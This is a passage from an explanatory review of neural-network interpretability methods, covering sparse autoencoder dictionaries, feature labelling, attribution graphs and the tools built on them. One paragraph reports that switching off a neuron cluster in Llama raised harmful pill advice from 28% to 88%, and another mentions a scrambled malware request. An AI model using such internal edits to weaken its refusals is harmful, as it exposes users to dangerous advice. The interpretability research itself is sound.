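An image with car parks and roofs, both at strength 1, gives x = (0.4, 0.8) and f = (0.4, 0.4, 0). The right features are active, but they are too weak because the two directions partly cancel, so x̂ is only (0.16, 0.32). Both superposition and this simple way of undoing it work best when concepts rarely occur together.

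The penalty on active features also makes their strengths too low. For the image with only roofs and λ = 0.1, the loss is (2 − f)² + 0.1f, which is lowest at f = 1.95 instead of 2. When Bal kept the same features active in the toy network and readjusted only their strengths, the strengths rose by 22.5% on average and the reconstruction error fell by 91%. Many newer dictionaries drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features for each input. Kerrigan and colleagues trained one with 6,144 features on a text classifier with 768 activations per token, and allowed eight features to be active at a time.

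### Too many features to read

According to *DECODE*, a typical dictionary has between 16,384 and 262,144 features. At one minute per feature, reading 16,384 would take 273 hours. Each dictionary covers only one layer. *ConceptViz* uses one for each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, for a total of 425,984 features, which would take about 7,100 hours to read at the same rate. The workload therefore grows with the number of layers, although polysemantic neurons can occur in a model of any depth.

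*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained one of the largest dictionaries, with about 34 million features, on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and that the company thought even this was orders of magnitude short of a complete set. One person would need about 65 years without a break to spend a minute on each feature.

Language models write the labels for features. A program collects texts that activate a feature and prompts a model to describe what they have in common. It then gives the description to a second model, often of the same kind, which predicts where the feature is active in other texts. The accuracy of those predictions is the label's score.

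This is circular, because if both models overlook the same pattern, nobody finds out. *C2R* (2026) provides some evidence that the graders are reliable, reporting a user study in which GPT-5-mini's judgements matched people's 97.3% of the time. But agreement with people is of limited use if the test is too easy.

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, shows that a program can score well on a common test of feature labels without using the labels. In this test, the grader is given a label and a short text with some tokens marked, and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. Chen examined 1,001 stored runs of the test for 500 features of GPT-2 Small. In the texts that activated a feature, the token with the strongest activation was nearly always in the middle, so a program could answer "yes" whenever the middle token was marked. This rule had an accuracy of 0.979,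 compared with 0.838 for the language models and 0.5 for guessing. The stored runs don't include the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software. If the software had placed the marks in the inactive texts at random, the rule would have scored 0.880.

The language models may not have used this shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. Chen also ran a test on ordinary text with the shortcut removed. A commercial decision model called Jev used the labels to predict each feature's activation token by token. Its predictions had a correlation with the true activations of 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. So the labels contain information about the features, but a high score on the usual test is weak evidence that a particular label is good.

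The scores are no better at comparing dictionaries. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored the labels of one dictionary five times and got nearly the same result each time (mean 0.839, standard deviation 0.004). But when Chanin trained four similar kinds of dictionary three times each, random variation between training runs obscured the differences between kinds.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison much like the randomisation test for attribution maps. They gave every feature a random direction and required it to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with that direction during training. The labels for this dictionary scored 0.88 on average, against 0.90 for a fully trained one. This is weaker evidence against trained features than the scores suggest, because the encoder was free to learn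 and the constraint still let training add a perpendicular component up to 0.6 times the length of the feature's final direction. When the team fixed the encoder at random values instead, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

### How dictionaries fail

Korznikov and colleagues also tested dictionaries on artificial data, where they knew which concepts were present. Each data point was a list of 100 numbers that combined about 20 of 3,200 possible concepts, some far more common than others. Four kinds of dictionary each explained about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the concepts and the fourth recovered 43%. The recovered concepts were almost all the most frequent ones. A dictionary can therefore rebuild activations fairly well and still lack most of the rare concepts, which may be the ones that matter to someone investigating an oddity like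 Disney World.

A concept in the dictionary may still be spread over several features. This is called splitting, and it is harmless if the parts make sense, such as full and empty car parks. *DECODE* gives an example where they do not. One feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had a separate feature. Each feature looked reasonable alone, and the fault was visible only when someone compared the two.

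The related problem of absorption occurs when a specialised feature represents part of what a general one should. The training penalty encourages this. Suppose representing "state" requires two directions at right angles, one for the spelling and one for the meaning, each at strength 1. Using two separate features incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them, with strength √2, gives the same reconstruction for a penalty of 1.41λ. In the population network, a "theme park" feature could absorb car parks in this way, and the car park feature would then be inactive on the Disney World image even though the network had detected car parks.

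Some features have no visible pattern, and others have one that the labeller misses. For example, if a feature is active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", the labeller might describe the subject of the sentences and overlook the misspellings.

Reconstruction error causes trouble when researchers edit a feature to test its effect. In the two-neuron example, the image with car parks and roofs had x = (0.4, 0.8), but the dictionary rebuilt it as (0.16, 0.32). If the analyst switches off the car park feature and puts the new reconstruction back into the network, the activations become (−0.24, 0.32). The second neuron has dropped from 0.8 to 0.32, although the car park direction doesn't involve that neuron. The change comes entirely from the dictionary's own error. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies,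 recommend adding only the difference that the edit makes:

x′ = x + W_dec(f′ − f)

This gives (0, 0.8), which changes only the first neuron.

### Features without the expected effect

Researchers who know a concept's direction often count the concept as found if a feature in the dictionary points in almost the same direction. Bal presented each of the 22 concepts in the toy network alone and checked whether the closest feature became active. Two of the 22 features never did in a good dictionary, compared with 17 in a deliberately poor one.

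The abstract gives the figure of 17, or 77%, as a share of the features that passed the usual similarity test, a cosine of at least 0.90, but the body of the paper identifies only one of the 17 as having passed. When Bal repeated the experiment with stricter control of the software, three of the 18 features that passed were inactive in the poor dictionary. In the good dictionary, the count was again two of 22.

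The two failures in the good dictionary came from opposite pairs. The dictionary had learned one feature for each shared axis, and ReLU lets that feature respond only to the concept on the positive side. The direction was almost perfect for the other concept, with a cosine above 0.999, but the feature stayed at zero. Yet when Bal pushed the activations backwards along the same direction, the concept appeared in the output, so a feature that fails to detect a concept can still be used to control it.

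Bal also tested a published dictionary for GPT-2 Small on 83 concepts, with a lower threshold of 0.5. Only seven passed, and one of those was inactive. With so few cases, it is hard to estimate how common the problem is in real models. More worryingly, a single feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

A successful edit can also mislead, because it shows that the feature can affect the output but not that it did so in the original prediction. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that changed the model's answer through a route the model had not been using.

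### When a dictionary is worth having

Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish four claims that papers often treat as one: that a dictionary recovers the true concepts, that people can interpret its features, that the features match what the model computes, and that the features are useful for a task. Much of the disagreement about sparse autoencoders comes from treating evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

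The case against dictionary features is strongest when the user already knows what to look for. The survey cites a benchmark in which researchers tried to make a Llama model answer in a chosen language. A direction calculated straight from the activations scored 84.5, and one calculated from dictionary features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the dictionary may not account for the whole gap. For predicting a known property, the survey recommends starting with a well-tuned probe. Dictionary features can also be used for steering, which means controlling a model's output by strengthening or weakening a feature. Ronge and colleagues reproduced the basic steering results with open dictionaries for Llama 3.1, but found that steering was fragile and depended on the layer, the strength of the change and the context.

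A dictionary has the advantage of not needing a list of concepts in advance. Anthropic's dictionaries contained features for specific things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, without anyone having to label training data for them. Some features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate dictionaries, not of the method itself. A dictionary seems most useful for suggesting what a model might be using, provided someone then tests the suggestion. An analyst with no idea what went wrong has more reason to use one than an analyst who already suspects car parks, who should train a probe instead.

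### Neuronpedia's feature pages

Neuronpedia is a public website with a page for each feature in many published dictionaries. Each page shows the feature's automatic label, often with the label's scores, above a list of texts that activate the feature. Tokens have a darker background where the feature is more active, so a reader can see whether it tracks a word, a topic or nothing obvious. Users can search the labels, test whether their own text activates a feature, and strengthen or weaken a feature while the model writes.

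*ConceptViz* reports that the examples for the Gemma 2 dictionaries come from 36,864 passages of 128 tokens and that GPT-4o mini wrote the labels. The passages total about 4.7 million tokens, so a feature that is active once in ten million tokens may have no examples. The passages in the runs Chen studied were only 17 tokens long, which can hide the context that activated the feature.

The site also gives little help in deciding which of 16,384 pages to open.

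### ConceptViz

*ConceptViz* lets the user start from a concept instead. The user types a word such as "plant", and the system offers a more precise wording. It converts the query and every feature's label into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and finds the labels closest to the query. It then counts how many of the best 10, 100 and 1,000 matches belong to each layer's dictionary and recommends the layers with the best average rank.

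After choosing a layer, the user sees its features as points on a map, where features with related labels are close together and a pin marks the query. The map shows how the labels relate rather than how the features do, so a mislabeled feature appears in the wrong place.

The view of a single feature makes bad labels easier to spot. It plots example texts by how strongly they activate the feature and how close their meaning is to the label. If the label is right, the texts lie along a diagonal. Texts away from the diagonal are worth reading because they activate the feature without fitting the label, or fit the label without activating the feature.

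In one demonstration, a user found a feature in layer 4 labelled "references to plants and plant-related topics". One text that activated it strongly but lay far from the diagonal used "plant" to mean a factory, so the user concluded that the feature mainly responded to the word. To test the feature's effect, the user gave the model the start of a sentence about a beautiful garden and varied the feature's strength. Raising it produced more botanical words, and lowering it moved the text away from plants. In another demonstration, a feature near the "superhero" query responded to Harry Potter but not to Hercules or Sun Wukong, so it seemed to represent characters from entertainment franchises.

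Twelve computer science students then used the system, spending 20 minutes looking for the feature most relevant to negative emotions and another 20 exploring a concept of their own. They liked the system, giving it average ratings of 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5 on ten questions. But the study had no comparison tool, and the published results don't include how many students found a suitable feature, so it can't show that *ConceptViz* leads to better interpretations than Neuronpedia's pages.

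### DECODE

A search by concept can find only features with a sensible label. *DECODE* is designed to find the features that lack one, and it sorts every feature in a dictionary into one of five categories. Its developers tested it on 16,384 features from layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B.

Three language models label each feature, and three tests score each label, giving nine scores per feature. To measure how far the labels agree, the system splits them into phrases, groups phrases with similar meanings and gives more weight to groups that contain phrases from more labellers. If each label has two phrases, and all three labels share one phrase but differ in the other, the agreement is 0.5. Agreement is useful evidence, though three models with similar training can make the same mistake. One of the labellers, Llama 3.1 70B, also does the grading, so the circularity is reduced but not eliminated.

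The user works through three stages, each with its own display:

1. Pairs of features with similar directions appear one above the other, with their example texts. The user decides whether they divide a concept arbitrarily, as with "sta" and "state".
2. For each remaining feature, the user reads the examples, looks for a pattern and compares it with the labels and scores.
3. If the labels are inadequate, the user decides whether they missed a pattern in the spelling or form of the words, missed one in the context, or had no pattern to find.

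There are too many features to label by hand, so a classifier learns from the user's decisions and labels the rest. The system chooses which cases to show the user, starting with typical ones from different parts of the data, then those the classifier is least confident about, and finally those where it is confident but two other classifiers disagree. A chart shows how many predictions change after each new label, which helps the user decide when to stop labeling.

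Three researchers with interpretability experience each spent about two hours on the task. The table shows how many features each researcher placed in a category by hand, followed by the total after the classifier labelled the rest.

| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary splitting | 26 → 57 | 16 → 18 | 14 → 42 |
| Well explained | 41 → 8,403 | 40 → 7,567 | 61 → 7,319 |
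| Label missed a pattern in form | 3 → 70 | 6 → 1,187 | 4 → 820 |
| Label missed a pattern in context | 2 → 731 | 3 → 243 | 2 → 590 |
| No coherent pattern | 16 → 7,123 | 20 → 7,369 | 25 → 7,613 |
| Total | 88 → 16,384 | 85 → 16,384 | 106 → 16,384 |

The experts categorized about 0.5–0.6% of the features by hand, so each hand label stands for an average of 155 to 193 features in the final totals. The extrapolation is weakest in the rare categories. For Expert 1, two hand labels in one category became 731 features, while three in another became only 70.

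To check the results, one of the developers consulted labels and reasons from Claude Opus 4.8, then labelled the 233 features that at least one expert had placed by hand. Against these labels, the experts' hand labels scored 0.60–0.65 and the extrapolated ones 0.23–0.29, on a measure that weights every category equally and reaches 1 for perfect agreement. The system had picked many of these features because they were difficult, so the classifier probably does better on ordinary ones. Combining all three experts' labels raised the score to 0.62, but every feature in the check then had at least one hand label, so this figure doesn't test the extrapolation.

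The main finding is that between 43% and 46% of the features had no coherent pattern. If this is right, better labelling would not help with those features, and the developers would have to retrain the dictionary. All three experts reached a similar total, which gives the finding some support, but they used the same kind of classifier and the same data. By default, the system also sends features with low scores straight to the third stage, and its developers chose the score threshold to divide the features roughly in half. Some of the agreement may come from that setting.

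The comparison with automation is more convincing. Of the features without a pattern, a version that relied only on the automatic scores identified 10% and labelled 58% as well explained. The individual experts, who looked at examples, identified 67–87%, counting the extrapolated labels.

One expert read the labellers' shared phrases before the examples and later reversed three decisions. The developers attribute this to anchoring, in which a first suggestion influences later judgement, and recommend that such displays show the examples first. Another expert wanted to enter text and see whether it activated the feature, as Neuronpedia allows.

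### Starting from the model's errors

Unlike these three displays, SAEfarer ranks features by the mistakes they accompany. Kerrigan and colleagues built it for models that sort texts into classes. For each feature, it compares the model's predictions with the correct classes on the texts that activate that feature. A user could find, for instance, which features most often accompany science articles that the model classified as business.

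Five PhD students tried it on a classifier of news articles and generally found the rankings helpful. They also found features they could not interpret, and one thought the tool would be "limited by the quality of the SAEs". The display showed only short extracts, so when a feature had a high error rate, users sometimes could not tell whether the model's prediction or the article's labelled class was wrong.

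The Disney World analyst could use the same ranking. She could train a dictionary on one layer of the population network and sort its features by the average overestimate on the images that activate them. Suppose the top feature responds to rows of parked coaches, a possible cause she had not considered. The ranking shows only that the feature and the errors occur together, so she would switch the feature off, leave the reconstruction error in place and run the 500 images again. If the estimates hardly changed, she would look for a second feature that also responds to coaches before rejecting them as the cause.

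## Following a computation from layer to layer

A dictionary of features describes what one layer represents, but not how that layer's features produce the next layer's. To explain the Disney World estimate fully, the analyst would have to trace the signal from the car parks through every layer, from the pixels to the output. A signal can take an enormous number of paths through a deep network.

### Counting the routes

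A network of 50 residual blocks has 2^50 routes, about a quadrillion. Most of them pass through roughly half of the blocks, but these long routes may carry very little signal. If each block passes on a tenth as much signal as its bypass, a route through k blocks has a weight of 0.1^k, and routes through ten blocks or fewer carry more than 99% of the total.

In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) found a similar pattern. In a 110-layer residual network, most of the gradient came from paths only 10 to 34 layers deep.

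Short routes are easier to follow, but a network of 50 blocks still has about 13 billion routes that pass through ten blocks or fewer. Displays therefore show each component once, as a node shared by all the routes through it, and leave out the components that seem to matter least.

### Displays of neurons and datapaths

AEVis (2018), from some of the researchers who built CNNVis, helps users find out why small, deliberate changes to an image make a classifier mislabel it. It takes a normal image and an altered one and, for each, searches for a datapath, a small set of neurons that is enough to preserve the network's prediction. Finding the smallest such set is intractable in general, so AEVis approximates it. It then draws the two datapaths side by side across the layers. If the network classifies an altered panda as a monkey, a user can see the layer where its datapath diverges from the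 normal panda's and open that layer to inspect the neurons.

Summit (2019) describes a whole class of images instead. It counts how often each channel is among the most active on the class's images, estimates how strongly channels in one layer influence those in the next, and draws the main channels and connections as a graph. The graph for the tench, a fish, included channels for hands and people, because many of the training photographs show anglers holding their catch. Summit's developers also called these diagrams attribution graphs, but each one summarises about a thousand images, so an oddity like Disney World would disappear, as it would in CNNVis's averages.

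The LM Transparency Tool (2024) explains individual predictions of transformers. The user picks a predicted token, and the tool traces the computation backwards from it, keeping only the connections whose contribution exceeds an adjustable threshold. Clicking on a component shows which tokens it promotes. However, the components are attention heads and neurons, which often have several unrelated functions.

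### Replacing the feed-forward networks

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, built its graphs from dictionary features instead. Its companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku correctly continued with "Austin". The researchers wanted to know whether the model had first identified the state as Texas or had memorised the answer.

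They began by training a replacement for the model's feed-forward networks. A sparse autoencoder would not do, because it rewrites a layer's activations without modelling what the feed-forward network does to them. A transcoder reads the feed-forward network's input and predicts its output through a few active features. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and can write to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones:

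a_k = JumpReLU(W_k x_k)

ŷ_k = D_{1→k} a_1 + D_{2→k} a_2 + … + D_{k→k} a_k

Here x_k is the running sum of activations at layer k, a_k holds the strengths of that layer's features, and D_{j→k} contains the directions in which features from layer j write to layer k. JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training brings each ŷ_k close to the real feed-forward output and penalises active features. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features across all layers.

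Features are allowed to write to many layers because depth can otherwise produce long chains of similar features. When the team trained a separate transcoder for each layer of an 18-layer research model, one graph contained a chain of seven links between features that all represented Copenhagen, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to features in layer 1. In a graph for a capital-city analogy, the average path from prompt to output had 2.3 links with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the separate ones.

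### Making the effects linear

The replacement is too inaccurate to use alone. For the 18-layer model, it predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, which the team had picked to avoid ones that were too easy. The researchers therefore add a fixed correction for each prompt they study, restoring whatever the transcoder missed at each layer and token. They also freeze the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values for that prompt.

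The corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original. This match is not evidence that the features are good, since the corrections would guarantee it even with a useless dictionary.

Freezing has the advantage of making the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The link from feature s to feature t is

A_{s→t} = a_s w_{s→t}

where a_s is the strength of s, and w_{s→t} adds up all the routes from s to t through bypasses and frozen attention that don't pass through another feature. If a Texas feature has strength 4 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, the link is 2. Apart from constant terms, a feature's input is the sum of the links that reach it.

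The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the candidate outputs and the corrections, which the researchers call error nodes. Error nodes have outgoing links but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains them.

### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of links. To decide what to keep, a program takes the absolute value of every link and scales the links into each node so that they add up to 1. With these values in a matrix A, it calculates

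B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The term A² covers routes with two links, A³ covers routes with three, and so on. B therefore adds up the strengths of all routes in the graph without listing them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the output "Austin" gets 50% of its input from "say Austin", 30% from "Texas", 10% directly from "Dallas" and 10% from an error node. "Say Austin" gets 60% from "Texas" and 40% from "say a capital". "Texas" gets 80% from "Dallas" and 20% from another error node. "Dallas" has three routes to the output, with strengths of 0.1, 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24. Its total influence is 0.58, although its direct link is weak. The error nodes have an influence of 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.22. If the rest comes from words in the prompt, the graph traces 78% of the influence back to the prompt, a share called the replacement score.

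By default, the program keeps the most influential nodes until they cover about 80% of the total influence, and then the links that cover about 98% of what remains. This often leaves hundreds of nodes.

Finally, the researchers manually name each feature after reading texts that activate it, and combine features with the same role into supernodes. One of the Texas features in the Dallas graph responds mainly to Texan law and government, but only the state matters for this prompt, so they group it with the other Texas features. In the simplified graph, "Dallas" activates "Texas", "capital" activates "say a capital", and both lead to "say Austin". There are also direct links from Dallas to Austin, so Haiku seems to have used both the two-step inference and a shortcut.

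### Testing the graph on the real model

A graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing feature strengths in Haiku itself. They had chosen the feature labels and groups before running these tests.

| Change to the features | Effect on other features | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" weaken; "say a capital" barely changes | Other state capitals |
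| Suppress "say a capital" | "Say Austin" weakens | Something other than a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland | – | Sacramento |

The swap is the best evidence for the two-step account, because it changes only the intermediate step and produces the answer that the account predicts. The changes in other features are weaker evidence. Ameisen and colleagues explain that when attention is frozen, the direct effect of one feature on the next follows almost automatically from how they calculate the link. Only effects further along the chain, especially the model's answer, could really show that the graph is wrong.

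The tests are also lenient in other ways. Setting a feature to zero often had too little effect, so the researchers pushed features to negative multiples of their original strength. They typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. In a more systematic test on 20 prompts, they switched off every feature in the 18-layer model's graphs. The rank correlation between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the actual effect was 0.72. That is high enough to use the graphs for forming hypotheses, but not to accept a graph without testing it.

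### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This fraction is their own judgement of a sample they chose, not a measured success rate. They also say that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Some graphs fail because the transcoder misses too much. Its normalised reconstruction error averaged 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku. The problem is worse on unusual text. When the team gave Haiku a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team could not trace why it refused.

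The effect of these errors grows as a signal passes through more layers. Ameisen and colleagues compared how the 18-layer model and its corrected replacement responded to the same small change. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and they diverged more with each further layer. A long chain in a graph is therefore less trustworthy than a short one.

Frozen attention causes a different kind of failure, which comes from the transformer architecture. When "Aunt" recurs in a passage about "Aunt Sally", Haiku can complete it with "Sally". The graph shows that this output came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" preceded it. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph led from option B to the answer B but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers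 call their graphs essentially useless for such prompts.

The graphs also leave out inactive features, which can matter as much as active ones. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why it answers a question about Michael Jordan, someone has to notice that these features are off. The researchers found them by comparing the Jordan prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

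It is also hard to generalise from one graph to others. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, so graphs for very similar behaviour may share few nodes.

### From language to images

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) adapted the method to FLUX.1[schnell], which generates an image by removing noise in a few steps. The model has separate streams of activations for the text prompt and the image. Each graph explains a single feature, such as one for red areas, at one layer, position and step, rather than the whole image. The transcoders in the case studies cover 16 of the model's 57 blocks.

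Across 86 graphs, the explanations were much more complete for text features than for image features. In pruned graphs for text features, other features accounted for 84% of the total contribution. For image features, they accounted for 46%, error nodes for 30%, and the model's inputs for 12%. Thresholds and pruning removed the rest.

Before pruning, the graphs for image features had a median of 10,356 nodes, because each position in the image had its own copies of the nodes. Merging positions reduced the median to 900, and pruning reduced it to 310. The graphs for text features were smaller at first but had a median of 493 nodes after pruning, because influence was spread over more features. At one minute per node, a person would need five hours to read a typical image graph and eight to read a typical text graph. The links are even less manageable, with medians of about 16,000 for image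 graphs and 61,000 for text graphs.

### What pruning hides

Ameisen and colleagues use a graph for another prompt to show what is lost by pruning. For this prompt, the model completes the acronym of an invented "International Advanced Security Group". Completeness is the share of the input to important nodes that the graph accounts for, counting pruned nodes as errors.

| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
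|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 makes it far easier to read but reduces completeness by 0.17. A node's absence from the smaller graph is weak evidence that it doesn't matter. Many weak nodes can matter together, like the weak links that CNNVis hides, and the program may remove them all because it ranks each node separately.

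Merging positions can also hide effects. If a feature adds 3 to the target at one side of an image and subtracts 3 from the target at the other side, the merged link is zero. Mazur and colleagues keep a map of where each merged feature is active, so a user can still see both places but can't see that their effects had opposite signs.

The cross-layer transcoder removes some structure before pruning begins. In the graph that separate transcoders produced for the Copenhagen prompt, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced one another over several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this, and Ameisen and colleagues accept that their simpler graph is unfaithful if the model really works this way.

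Turning a pruned graph into a diagram of supernodes removes still more detail. People leave out "boring" features, such as those that register that a prompt is about mathematics, even though the model needs them. The researchers deliberately don't measure the completeness of these final diagrams, which are what most readers see.

### Grouping neurons automatically

Lindsey and colleagues say that an experienced user can often spot the key mechanisms in ten minutes, but needs one to two hours to get the overall picture. That is too slow for hundreds of graphs, and two projects from 2026 automate the grouping and labelling.

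In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) group components by what they do instead of by the texts that activate them. They traced the ordinary neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. Each neuron's attribution profile records how much each input token contributed to its activation and how much the neuron raised or lowered each candidate output.

To compare two neurons, ADAG calculates the cosine similarity u of their input profiles and v of their output profiles. It sets negative values to zero and takes the harmonic mean, 2uv/(u + v). If u = 0.9 and v = 0.1, the result is 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.5. This keeps apart neurons that respond to the same words but have opposite effects on the output. A person chooses the number of clusters, and a standard algorithm sorts the neurons into them. One language model then writes labels for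 each cluster, and each label's score reflects how well another model predicts the profiles from it.

The team tested this on questions like the one about Dallas. With 64 clusters, almost no pairs of neurons in the same cluster had completely opposite effects, compared with 10% of pairs under a common clustering method. But the clusters were not sharply separated, scoring 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1.

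To test the labels alone, the researchers compared the model's labels with an expert's for eight supernodes that people had made by hand. For inputs, the predictions had almost the same average correlation with the true profiles (0.77 for the model and 0.78 for the expert). For outputs, the model did better, with 0.81 against 0.65. The comparison favours the model because its labels were the best of 20 attempts.

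Switching off clusters gave more direct evidence. Llama's probability for "Austin" was normally 96.5%. Switching off a cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered it to 52.7% and raised the probability of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. When a cluster labelled "capital city first token" was switched off, the probability of "Texas" was 93.4%. Most other clusters had little effect when switched off individually.

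ADAG also helped with a problem that had no known answer. An unusual prompt sometimes led Llama to give dangerous advice about taking pills. ADAG found a cluster that was active on the word "pills" and seemed to suppress such advice. Switching off this cluster raised the share of harmful answers from 28% to 88%, although about a fifth of the answers also became incoherent.

### Letting a language model annotate the graph

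*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) takes a simpler approach, using graphs of Gemma 2 2B made with ordinary single-layer transcoders. GPT-5 mini describes each feature based on five example texts and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the rest in batches, and makes a final pass to merge, rename or drop groups. This costs roughly 3–6 cents for a graph with about 80 nodes and 61 cents for one with about 585.

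The researchers compared the groups with those in 15 human-annotated graphs. In one test, a language model read a group's description and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group. In the other, it had to pick the five texts out of ten that activated a feature in the group.

| Grouping | Correct features | Correct texts |
|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Pipeline, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
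| Pipeline, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The feature test probably overstates the pipeline's performance. The pipeline sorts features by their written descriptions, and groups whose members have similar descriptions score better on the test. The wrong options also come from ungrouped features. When the pipeline has processed every feature, the ungrouped ones are those it classified as irrelevant, so they are easy to rule out. People grouped only about 34 features per graph, so their ungrouped features may include some that would have fitted a group. The pipeline and the people did about equally well on the text test, which depends less on the wording of the descriptions.

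The pipeline produced a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of 100 questions that require one. It missed suitable features in two of the other three graphs, and the third had none. Strengthening the groups generally made the right answer more likely and suppressing them made it less likely, which confirms that they influenced the model's answers. However, the task suits the pipeline, because its instructions favour specific place names and give "say California" as an example of a good label. On arithmetic, Patel and colleagues found the labels too coarse to capture the known structure. The pipeline also ignores each feature's layer and position and the links between features.

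Fast annotation lets researchers search for behaviour they did not anticipate. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia passages, had a language model rate how interesting the graphs were, and then read the ten rated highest. They found two worth reporting. In one, the text described a highway that follows "the North", and the model under study continued with "Fork". River features were already active although the text had not mentioned water, and the model went on to name a river. The yield was small, but reading all the graphs by hand, at an hour each, would have taken about six months of full-time work.

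### Working with a graph on screen

Lindsey and colleagues count their interactive interface among their most important contributions, because the raw graphs were of little use without it. Users can click on a node to see its links, example texts and the tokens it promotes. They can also follow a path back towards the prompt and group nodes into supernodes. In *Circuit-Tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) made the method available as an open library and through Neuronpedia. The library's page, *circuit-tracer*, describes the same browser interface, along with functions that set a feature to any value and show how the output changes.

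*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) combines training, labelling, graphs and interventions in one open package. Users can group features into clusters, draw links between them, and then strengthen or suppress a whole cluster while the program calculates the effect in the background. They can therefore test a hypothesis in the same place where they formed it, which La Rosa and colleagues found to be the weakest part of visual analytics. Draye and colleagues evaluated the software's speed and the quality of its graphs, but not whether it helps people reach better explanations.

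Intervening on a cluster of features can work better than intervening on one, because when several features do the same job, suppressing one leaves the others to do it. Mazur and colleagues asked FLUX for objects in unusual colours, such as a white stop sign. The unmodified model produced the requested colour in 36% of images. Suppressing one feature for red raised this to 56%, and suppressing it together with three related features from its attribution graph raised it to 82%. Choosing the three additional features by how often they were active together with the red feature gave 77%, which was not significantly lower, but ruined the object in 22% of images instead of 14%. The graph's main advantage over this method was therefore that it ruined fewer objects. Other ways of choosing the three features did much worse. Taking those most active on the prompt gave 64%, and choosing them by contrast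 with a neutral prompt gave 23% and ruined the object in three quarters of the images.

Training the transcoder still takes a lot of computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end graphics processor, for a two-billion-parameter model and about 3,800 hours for a nine-billion-parameter one. Draye and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder for a one-billion-parameter Llama model in 17 hours on eight such processors. Their software can also compress the recorded activations, which reduced them from about 20 terabytes to 4.

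The Disney World analyst could try this only if her population network were a transformer, since the method replaces feed-forward networks. The output node would be the population estimate. Graphs for FLUX took about 40 minutes each, and at that speed her 500 overestimated images would take one processor two weeks. It would be faster to trace a few typical images, form a cluster for car parks, and suppress it on all 500. If the estimates stayed too high, she could check the error nodes, because a graph with large errors may not contain the real cause.

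## Testing whether the display helps people understand

After working through maps, features and graphs, the Disney World analyst may feel that she understands the population network, but she could be wrong even if everything on her screen is accurate. To find out whether a display helps, researchers have to give people a task that requires understanding the model and compare their results with those of people who did the same task without the display.

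### What counts as understanding

Four kinds of task have right and wrong answers.

| Task | Example for the population network | What success shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | Say whether the network will overestimate a new image | The person has learned a rule that works on new cases | The rule may fit the outputs but not the computation |
| Find a planted fault | Discover that researchers trained the network to react to swimming pools | The display can reveal faults of this kind | Real faults may be harder to see |
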